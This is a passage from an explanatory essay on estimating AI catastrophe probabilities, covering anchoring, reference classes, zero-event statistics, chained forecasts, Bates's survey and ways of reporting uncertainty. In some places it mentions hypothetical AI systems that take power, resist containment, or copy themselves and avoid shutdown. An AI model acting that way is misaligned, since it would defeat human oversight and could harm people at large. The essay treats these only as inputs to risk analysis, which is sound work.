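To see how much the missing average matters, suppose we shrink AI estimates anyway. It makes sense to do this in log-odds:

logit(p′) = logit(a) + b × [logit(p) − logit(a)]

Here logit means the log-odds, p is the original estimate, a is the anchor, p′ is the corrected estimate, and b is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the anchor to keep. In this illustration b is 0.46, the slope for the earnings forecasts. That slope described growth rates in percentage points, and there is no reason to think it is right for the log-odds of a catastrophe.

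An estimate of 25% has log-odds of −1.10 and an anchor of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, a gap of about 1.85. Keeping 46% of the gap gives −2.94 + 0.85, or about −2.10, which is a probability of 11%. The table gives results for other anchors and for an original estimate of 0.38%.

| Original estimate | Anchor of 0.1% | Anchor of 5% | Anchor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 11% | 38% |
| 0.38% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.2% |

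The 25% is the concerned group's initial estimate in the debate, and the 0.38% is the superforecasters' median for extinction in the tournament. Depending on the anchor, the same correction either divides the 25% by almost 18 or raises it by half. In this example, the choice of anchor matters more than the choice of initial estimate, because switching from the lowest anchor to the highest multiplies the corrected odds by about 42, while switching from 0.38% to 25% multiplies them by only about 8.

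The table also shows that low estimates can be overextreme. If 5% is the sensible starting point, someone who says 0.38% has moved too far from it, like an analyst who forecasts 22% growth. Their estimate should be about four times as high. The earnings record therefore doesn't favour either the sceptics or the worried.

Analysts' forecasts were too high on average, but that doesn't show whether probabilities of AI catastrophe are too high or too low. High growth is good news for a company, so the analysts were too optimistic. If AI forecasters were too optimistic in the same way, their probabilities of catastrophe would be too low. But AI forecasters have no brokerage clients to please, so they may not share the analysts' bias.

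An anchor of around 0.1% might appeal to someone who starts from the fact that no technology has wiped out humanity. The 5% anchor is the AI researchers' median, although one group's opinion is a weak anchor for correcting another's. The case for 50% is that it represents complete ignorance. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" and argues that someone who has no idea should say 50%. Anyone who gives a different number must know something and should explain what it is.

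The 50% figure depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about which outcome is more likely would give extinction a probability of one half if the outcomes are extinction and survival, but one third if they are extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither. Alexander makes a similar objection to people who list 100 possible futures and conclude that extinction, being one of them, has a 1% chance.

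The right value of b is also uncertain, and it should probably be lower for AI than for earnings. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes a theory that people judging proportions rely more on a prior estimate when they are less sure of what they have seen. The same principle would mean keeping less of a forecast that has little evidence behind it. With an anchor of 5%, an estimate of 25% would become 7.7% if b were 0.25 and 5% if b were zero.

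Shrinking a forecast also risks repeating an adjustment that the forecaster has already made. *Dissecting Bayes* uses the same equation to describe errors in people's own judgments. Participants estimated probabilities from small samples of points and overestimated the small and medium probabilities. If superforecasters do this, they may have already pulled their 0.38% up from a smaller number.

A different argument for suspecting very low estimates comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The theory might be wrong, or the model, or the arithmetic. The overall probability is

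P(sound) × estimate + P(flawed) × probability if flawed

Suppose you accept the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but think there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and your estimate would be 5% if it were. Your overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.84%, more than twice the original estimate. The same doubts about the concerned group's reasoning would only lower its estimate from 25% to 23%.

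Ord and colleagues developed the argument to assess physical risks such as those from the Large Hadron Collider, for which scientists had calculated extremely small probabilities of disaster. It has less force against the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which is not that small. It also requires you to decide what probability you would assign if the reasoning behind the estimate failed. If you chose 0.1% instead of 5%, the argument would lower their estimate slightly.

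### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nobody can supply a sound anchor. It argues that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction, generalising from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% or so with the choice of data. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but it can be done. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left, but Tetlock points out that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor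 accept that this works for politics, but they think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's real-world example is asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the rate of impacts too large for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the closest equivalent is to estimate how much computation the human brain does and assume that a machine would need about as much to match it. Even if that were right, forecasters could not infer from it whether people would lose control of the machine.

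The probabilities in Carlsmith's six-step argument come from the remaining approach, subjective judgment, rather than from a theory, although the argument is structured like a deduction. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written explanations relied on speculation rather than models, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

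People sometimes trust a forecaster's unexplained judgment because the forecaster has a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the record has to be on similar questions. If someone who had correctly predicted several elections said that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing.

They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and giving a high number can signal commitment to the cause. Scoring rules might also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean towards the top of their range.

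The point about selection is good. The tournament's experts are an example, since many of them had links to effective altruism. The point about scoring is weaker. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, your probability should be the average, about 5%. Reporting 5% isn't an exaggeration, even though it looks high on a log scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. That is a view about who should bear the burden of proof in policy, not evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low. The forecasters who made the estimates also underestimated AI progress, which is at least some reason to check whether their estimates are too low.

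### Replies to the critique

A Metaculus staff member replied that probabilities are useful even for events with no clear reference class, because the alternative is words like "negligible", which different people understand differently. People also have to judge one-off events all the time. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters tracked an unusual event as evidence came in, but they had troop movements to watch and only had to wait ten weeks.

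The reply also gives an example of how numbers can clarify a disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the first person is shocked and raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in 1,000, while the second moves only to 10.2%.

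The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 already contributes one in 100,000 to their overall probability, which is ten times the figure they gave. This is quite a good argument for using numbers, since nobody could have found the mistake if they had only said "negligible".

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers, who had no large statistical trials to draw on, had warned against launching it. The paper argues that when people can't avoid a decision, they have to work with contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the engineers were in a better position than AI forecasters, because they could learn from 24 earlier shuttle flights, some of which had come back with damaged seals.

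Both replies show that rough probabilities can be useful, but neither offers a better way to produce them. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that every estimate is unreliable, the risk is not necessarily low. Alexander gives the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, which also has no base rate, though few people would be reassured by that.

titotal is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, and thinks the estimates are more likely to confuse people than inform them. Some of titotal's reasons apply even where there are plenty of data. Researchers have compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the frequency of attacks falls with the number of deaths in a regular pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover attacks with up to a few thousand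 deaths, and extinction would be millions of times larger. If the line on the graph curved down very slightly, the answer would be at least 1,000 times lower.

There is also no natural limit to how wrong such an estimate can be. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it must be more than ten thousand and less than about a billion. Nothing obvious rules out a probability of extinction of one in ten or one in a trillion. This may be why the wording of a question matters so much. In the survey of college graduates, the median probability of extinction from AI was 2% when the question used percentages and 1 in 30 million when it used odds.

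Breaking a forecast into steps can make it too low. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably able to survive the rest. Carlsmith tried to avoid this by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, but it is hard to imagine each new situation fully enough to do that well.

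### Choosing a reference class

In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that any single event belongs to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is a problem only for people who think each event has a single true probability. If probabilities are models' predictions, different models can give different answers. That seems right as philosophy. In practice, though, people choose between models by checking their calibration. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so people still have to argue about which reference class is most relevant.

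Alexander shows that estimates can differ widely depending on which past events are used for comparison. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since farming began, and none has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. But a more intelligent human-like species has also arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, and by his account it wiped out its predecessor every time, which makes the base rate about 100%. He says that people on the forum LessWrong call this kind of argument over comparisons "reference class tennis".

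Laplace's rule gives a nonzero probability even to an event that has never happened. It estimates the chance as (times the event has happened + 1)/(number of cases + 2), so 100 inventions without a disaster give 1/102, or about 1%. But most inventions, like the plough or the printing press, had no plausible way to kill everyone. If you count only the ones that did, and judge that there were ten, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%. The rule also assumes a probability of 50% when there are no cases, which brings back the anchor that represents complete ignorance.

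*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that being a new technology isn't enough to put something's risk far above the historical base rate, since so many technologies have never caused a catastrophe. It would be more informative to ask what AI has in common with things that have caused catastrophes. For species extinctions, the usual causes include climate change, natural disasters, invasive species and humans. People who worry about AI think it could resemble the last two.

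Species extinctions, as a reference class, give much higher figures, but the figures depend on which species you count. Early human species disappeared after more capable ones arose, and many large mammals disappeared after humans arrived, but rats and crows have done well alongside people. Extinctions also tend to have several causes, so it is hard to say how many were due to a more intelligent competitor. The Neanderthal extinction is also an unusual case, because Neanderthals interbred with modern humans.

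At most, these cases are evidence of what might happen after somebody builds an AI that is more capable than people and pursues its own goals. To get an overall probability, you have to multiply by the chance that somebody builds one. If you thought that chance was 20% and that half of all species in such a position die out, you would get 10%. Mammoths also had no part in designing humans, whereas people design AI systems and can test and retrain them. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people will be able to keep doing this.

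Earlier predictions of doom have a terrible record. Bailey (2023) recalls in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s. If AI warnings belong in the same category, the probability of catastrophe is close to zero.

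This class is skewed because people who collect failed prophecies tend to choose the most confident and famous ones. Russell's odds amount to a 75% chance of extinction, so humanity's survival counts against him. But if somebody gives ten separate dangers a 10% chance each, about nine of them should fail to happen, so a list of disasters that never came can't show that this person was wrong. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he has repeatedly tried and failed to find a strong version of the argument from failed predictions.

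*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that people can check must have failed, however dangerous the world has been. Researchers call this selection effect the "anthropic shadow". It doesn't excuse Ehrlich, because billions of people would have survived his famines and noticed that he was right. It also wouldn't apply to most AI catastrophes as the tournament defined them, because up to 90% of people could survive one.

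People who expected dramatic change from AI have recently predicted well. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and criticising its focus on AI in an article. He now thinks he was badly wrong. Some of the people he met there went on to do influential work in AI, while the universities, banks and insurers that he had expected to notice anything important mostly didn't. He adds that two forecasters from this community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main mistake was underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

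The record looks different if you go back further. Forecasters in the 1960s expected sophisticated, high-IQ machines by 2000, so some of the people who said AI was coming were decades too early. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. He works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has supported work on AI risk for years.

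*Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts to show that people who correctly predict an extreme event may be worse forecasters overall. Someone who makes wild predictions about everything will correctly predict more extreme events than a careful person. This is a reason to discount someone whose only success was saying in 2015 that AI would be huge, but it applies less well to Cotra and Wildeford, who were accurate on a set of ordinary questions about the following year.

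Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress wouldn't settle which anchor to use. The people Matthews came to trust agreed that AI could matter enormously and would probably improve quickly, but he says they disagreed in 2015 about how dangerous it was and still do.

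## How precise an AI catastrophe probability can be

Two forecasters who agree on a reference class might still put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and 5%. Moving from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, which requires evidence 5.2 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Surgeons can get evidence that strong by counting the outcomes of past operations, but AI forecasters have far fewer relevant cases to count.

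### Counting cases without a catastrophe

When keyhole surgery became popular in the 1990s, some surgeons reported long series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication may be possible even if it hasn't happened yet. If its probability is p in each operation, the chance of n operations in a row without it is

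(1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual statistical threshold, a clean record rules out a value of p if that value would give less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Ruling out 5% takes 59 cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. Ruling out 1% takes 299 cases, and ruling out the superforecasters' 0.38% would take 787. For more than 30 cases, Eypasch and colleagues estimate the highest risk still compatible with a clean record as about 3/n, where n is the number of cases.

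There are no comparable cases for human extinction. A forecast to 2100 covers about 74 years, so observing 59 periods of that length would take nearly 4,400 years. Smaller accidents are easier to count, but titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to show a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

With so few cases, the answer depends heavily on the prior, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors designed to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. Laplace's rule, for example, put the risk at about 8% after ten harmless inventions. Another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a case where Laplace's rule adds a whole one. It gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and like Laplace's prior it contains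 no information about AI.

Some people use the upper limit as their estimate to be cautious, but the overestimate compounds when they combine several risks. Suppose two independent safeguards have each worked in 60 tests out of 60. The upper limit for each one's failure rate is 3/60, or 5%, while Laplace's rule gives 1/62, or 1.6%. The chance of both failing is then 0.25% by the first method and 0.026% by the second. Using the upper limit makes each estimate about three times as high and the combined estimate almost ten times as high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same compounding.

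### Scores and warning signs

Scoring rules barely distinguish between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will get a Brier score of 0.00001 and a forecast of 5% will get 0.0025. A forecaster could improve their score by about as much as that difference by answering 49.75% instead of 50% on a single ordinary question, if the answer turned out to be no.

More questions would help, but slowly. Suppose a series of independent risks each have a true probability of 5%, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 0.38%. The second forecaster is wrong but scores slightly better every time nothing happens. After 13 questions, there is still a 51% chance that nothing has happened and the second forecaster is ahead. The first event would then erase as much as that forecaster could gain from about 36 questions where nothing happens.

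The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities, but mainly when the event happens. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better. The 0.38% forecast would score −5.6 after a catastrophe and −0.004 without one, compared with −3.0 and −0.05 for the 5% forecast.

Forecasters can also look for warning signs that will appear sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists to find early indicators of extinction from AI. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the four most informative. For each indicator, people estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 if it happens and if it doesn't, and the difference between the two estimates shows how much they think it matters.

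Those answers are still judgments, and even a good indicator may not be strong enough to raise an estimate from 1% to 5%. In the institute's example from the structured debate, an alarming answer raised a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.37%. That multiplies the odds by about 3.5, but reaching 5% would require multiplying them by 5.2. A second, independent warning sign of the same strength would raise the estimate above 10%, but warning signs about AI are rarely independent.

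Once the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about long-term risk. A clear pattern would be a reason to trust one group more than another, but it wouldn't show that the more trusted group's estimate was right to within a factor of five.

### How errors multiply in a chain

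Breaking a catastrophe into steps, as Carlsmith did, makes the reasoning easier to criticise but doesn't make the overall probability precise. Six steps with a 60% probability each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. At 50% each the result is 1.6%, and at 70% it is 11.8%. An overall probability of 1% requires about 46% for each step, and 5% requires about 61%. Choosing between 46% and 61% would be hard to defend for a question such as whether people could regain control of a misbehaving AI.

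When a forecaster multiplies six probabilities together, the likely error in the result depends on whether the errors in the six are related. If each probability is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 and the errors are unrelated, some cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. If the forecaster is generally pessimistic and makes every probability 1.3 times too high, the product is 4.8 times too high.

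The steps can also be related, which makes simple multiplication misleading. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each step has an average chance of 60%, and multiplying those averages gives 4.7% again. But the correct probability is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or about 27%.

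A forecaster can avoid this error by taking account of the earlier steps. The first step has a 60% chance. If it happens, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the second step should get 75%, the third 84%, and the last close to 90%. If the later probabilities don't rise like this, the overall estimate may be too low, unless the steps are unrelated.

Omitting routes also makes the total too low. If a chain gives 1% and you think the routes it leaves out have a combined probability of 4%, the total risk is between 4% and 5%, depending on how much they overlap. So you can't work out whether the overall risk is 1% or 5% from an estimate for one route, even a perfect one. Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high instead.

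The estimate depends even more on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 60% chance, multiplying gives a 4.7% chance of catastrophe. If survival requires six things to go right, each with a 60% chance, the same multiplication gives a 95% chance of catastrophe. Some people who worry about AI think the second case is closer to the truth.

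### Bates's "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argues that people overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each step is. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy seeking arguments that could change its estimates of AI risk. The essay's best-known result is a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if someone builds artificial general intelligence.

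Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to at least some degree. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The average answers ranged from 57% for AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity to 97% for people having strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%.

A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, choosing separately each time, and multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. The results represent the range of views in the community. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

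Low answers affect a product much more than high ones do. If four steps have a 60% chance each and a fifth has a 10% chance, the total risk can't exceed 1.3%, even if the last step is certain. As a result, about half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around one in 20 gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, with some chance that we live in a very dangerous one.

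The 1.6% comes from averaging the log-odds of the results and converting that average back into a probability. This method gives great weight to tiny probabilities, because one in a million is very far from 1% in log-odds. Other averages of the same survey are much higher, as Bates's own figures and replies to readers show.

| Calculation | Ordinary average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |
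| Each person's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Several readers objected that the ordinary average is the right one for a probability. If a house is equally likely to have good wiring, with a 1% chance of fire this year, or bad wiring, with a 49% chance, then the chance of a fire is 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives 9%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would lose money. The readers are right if the simulations represent possible worlds with different levels of risk.

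Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from how Bates averaged the answers, rather than from the sampling. When a computer picks an answer for each step independently, the ordinary average of the products has to equal the product of the ordinary averages, apart from chance. Here the two were 9.6% and 9.7%, so uncertainty about the steps does not by itself reduce the overall probability. The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the log-odds for each step, which gives more weight to answers close to 100%.

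Mixing people's answers also removes the correlations among the answers each person gave. In one reader's example, Aida gives each step 10% and Bjorn gives each step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, so the ordinary average is 47%. If a computer picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%. In the actual survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the average from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates thought the correlations were too weak to undermine the main argument, but including them nearly doubles the ordinary average.

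The inputs are as questionable as the averages. A few very low answers pulled the 1.6% down, and it rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step. The spread of answers also measures how much 42 people disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. If they had all answered 50% because they had no idea, the method would have shown no uncertainty.

Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any average of it. That is reasonable if people can learn which kind of world they live in. The owner of the house would want the wiring inspected, even though the overall chance of fire is 25%. In Bates's model, one of the most useful things to find out is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The self-described experts were much more pessimistic about this step, at 76% compared with 57% for the whole group.

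### Do fine-grained probabilities beat rounded ones?

Good forecasters can make quite fine distinctions between probabilities on short-range questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered subjects such as elections, economic growth and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

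Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider category and checked whether its Brier score got worse. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table gives the average percentage increase in error.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal categories | 31.4 | 562.0 |
| Three equal categories | 11.8 | 236.1 |
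| Seven equal categories | 1.9 | 40.4 |
| Seven unequal categories used by US intelligence | 0.7 | 6.1 |

The superforecasters' percentages look very large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Their median increases in error were lower, at 142% for two categories and 10% for seven equal ones, but they still lost more accuracy than anyone else. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

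The results differ sharply between groups for small probabilities, which are the most relevant to AI catastrophe. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts of 0–14% to the middle of that range, superforecasters' errors rose by 86% on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average error rose by 3.4%, but the median fell slightly, so rounding improved the typical result. Another study of the same project, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), found that forecasters were well calibrated overall but slightly overconfident, especially in their most confident forecasts.

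Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But the study can't show whether anyone can tell 0.38% from 1%. Its logarithmic scoring treated every 0% as 1%, and the Brier score barely separates such small numbers. The lowest category used by US intelligence also includes both 1% and 5%, yet rounding to that scale worsened superforecasters' scores by only 1.7% at the median.

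The bigger problem is that people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. They found similar benefits at the project's shorter and longer horizons, but even the longer ones ended long before 2100.

The ability to make fine distinctions also seems to depend partly on practice, and AI forecasters can't practise on a series of AI catastrophes. People who answered more questions could distinguish more levels of probability, although part of this may be because larger samples make small differences easier to detect. Working in teams and an hour of training in probability also helped, and AI forecasters can do both. Education and numeracy made little difference once Friedman and colleagues had accounted for skill.

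### What each kind of evidence can support

Careful judgment can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within an order of magnitude at best. A forecaster might have good reasons to think the risk is nearer 1% than 0.01%, but probably not to prefer 3% to 5%. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps is also imprecise, since moving each of six probabilities ten points either way can change the result from 1.6% to 11.8%. The published estimates don't agree even on the order of magnitude, as the two groups in the structured debate ended at 0.12% and 20%.

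Rankings are often more reliable than the numbers behind them. Someone who exaggerates every risk may still put them in the right order. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, lists dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five risks with the most severe expected harm. That list is more useful than the half-point gap between the two risks rated most likely to become catastrophic (21.5% and 21.0%). The ranking is still rough, because different experts rated different risks.

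New evidence can show which way an estimate should move even when the estimate itself is doubtful. If evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who put it at 20% should both raise their estimates, though they could disagree about how much. A forecaster who goes from 4% to 5% after such a finding is therefore telling you that the risk now looks higher, even though neither number is accurate to within one percentage point.

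Many people in effective altruism argue that even a made-up number is better than none, an argument titotal traces to an old blog post by Scott Alexander. Even people who know very little about a question can usually rule out most possible answers, and a rough guess shares that knowledge with others. If they say only "I don't know", whoever has to make a decision will probably use their own guess.

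The argument has some force for AI catastrophe. If 2% is ten times too high, the true figure is 0.2%, which is still about 28 times the estimated chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, so even an estimate that rough would be enough to rank the two risks. Friedman and colleagues also found that vagueness makes even weak forecasters less accurate. When they reduced the forecasts of untrained people working alone to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average error rose by 15%.

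titotal's answer is that a made-up number will probably be a bad one, so people should keep track of which numbers come from data and which don't. The survey of college graduates shows how bad it can be, since the format of the question changed their estimates so much. Averaging more answers like those wouldn't help much. A rough number is worth more when the person giving it can explain why it isn't ten times higher or lower.

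## How to report the estimate

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum gives a probability of AI catastrophe to two decimal places. The estimate was higher than the writer's previous one, mostly because the method had changed and partly because of new evidence. The writer's arguments pointed to 42.22%, and the old method of discounting them had cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten. Anyone who saw only "17.42%" would think it far more precise than it was, and wouldn't know how much it depended on the discount.

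### Six ways to write 5%

Suppose a forecaster wants to report the chance that, within some five-year period by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of the people alive. The forecaster starts with the expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, which were 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. The estimate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 5%. The table shows six ways to report it.

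| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 5% | Hides how good the evidence is |
| Range | 3% to 8% | Could mean several different things |
| Full distribution | A curve showing how plausible each value is, with an average of 5% | Needs more detail than the forecaster has |
| Set of probabilities | Every value from 3% to 8%, with none preferred | Doesn't say which value to act on |
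| Verbal scale | "Very unlikely" | Readers interpret the words differently |
| Number and evidence | 5%, based on weak evidence | Readers may change the number to allow for the weak evidence |

People can easily mistake a bare number for a measurement. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. Viewers would probably take this as a fact, not as the strategist's opinion.

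### What a range can mean

The economist Manski argues that when policy analysts' conclusions depend on assumptions they can't support, they should report ranges instead of pretending to be certain. Readers also need to know what quantity a range describes. The finance chiefs gave ranges for a stock market return, which could later be checked against the actual return. But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome can show that its probability was between 3% and 8%.

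A range can show how much the forecaster expects to change their mind. Suppose their current estimate is 5%, and they see a 20% chance that evaluators will report by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They would raise their estimate to 9% if that happens and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. The range is then 4% to 9%, and the weighted average is still 5% (0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4%). Anyone can check in 2030 whether the forecaster's new estimate is inside the range, although this only tests how well they predicted their own opinion.

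A range can also show how much experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median for this outcome was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. A range of 2.1% to 12% doesn't show how sure any of them were. Experts may each be confident even when they disagree widely, and they may agree closely because they have read the same arguments.

The 3% to 8% in the table has a third meaning. It shows how the estimate changes with one assumption, the probability of rapid progress. If the forecaster made that probability 10% instead of 40%, the estimate would be about 3%, and at 70% it would be about 8%. The range doesn't account for possible errors in the panel's 2% and 10%. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes an online tool for testing more of the assumptions. Users enter their own probabilities for different routes to catastrophe, then see how sensitive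 their total is to each one.

One of these ranges can be wide while another is narrow. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence*, make a similar point about intelligence analysts, who might say they are confident because their evidence is reliable, because reasonable people would agree with them, or because new information is unlikely to change their minds. A doctor may know little about a patient today but expect a test to settle the diagnosis tomorrow. With AI catastrophe, the evidence is weak and decisive evidence may not arrive for decades.

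### Two estimates of 5%

A full distribution can show how easily an estimate should change. Suppose two engineers each think a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing a test, but one has much more experience with it. Statisticians often describe such opinions with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works like a record of a failures and b successes. Its average is a/(a + b). After more tests, the estimate becomes

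(a + new failures)/(a + b + new tests)

The first engineer's opinion is Beta(1, 19), which is like having seen one failure in 20 tests, and the second engineer's is Beta(50, 950), which is like having seen 50 failures in 1,000.

| | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(50, 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 5% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of the distribution | 0.3% to 14.6% | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| Estimate after one failure in ten tests | 6.7% | 5.05% |
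| Estimate after no failures in ten tests | 3.3% | 4.95% |

Both engineers should accept the same bets on the next test, because each thinks it has a 5% chance of failing. The difference matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for ten more tests, which could change the first engineer's estimate a lot but would barely change the second's.

Nobody can count AI catastrophes the way engineers count failures, so any curve a forecaster chooses is partly arbitrary. Beta(0.1, 1.9) also has an average of 5%, but one event in ten trials would raise that average to 9.2%. A forecaster who has trouble deciding between 3% and 5% is unlikely to have good reasons for preferring one of these curves.

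### Lohn's Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes separately describing the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the forecaster's ignorance. The method comes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, and Lohn explains it using a six-sided die with one face showing a star, two blank and three hidden.

Belief is the strength of the evidence for something. One of the six faces definitely has a star, so your Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two faces are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The difference between the two, 3/6, is your ignorance.

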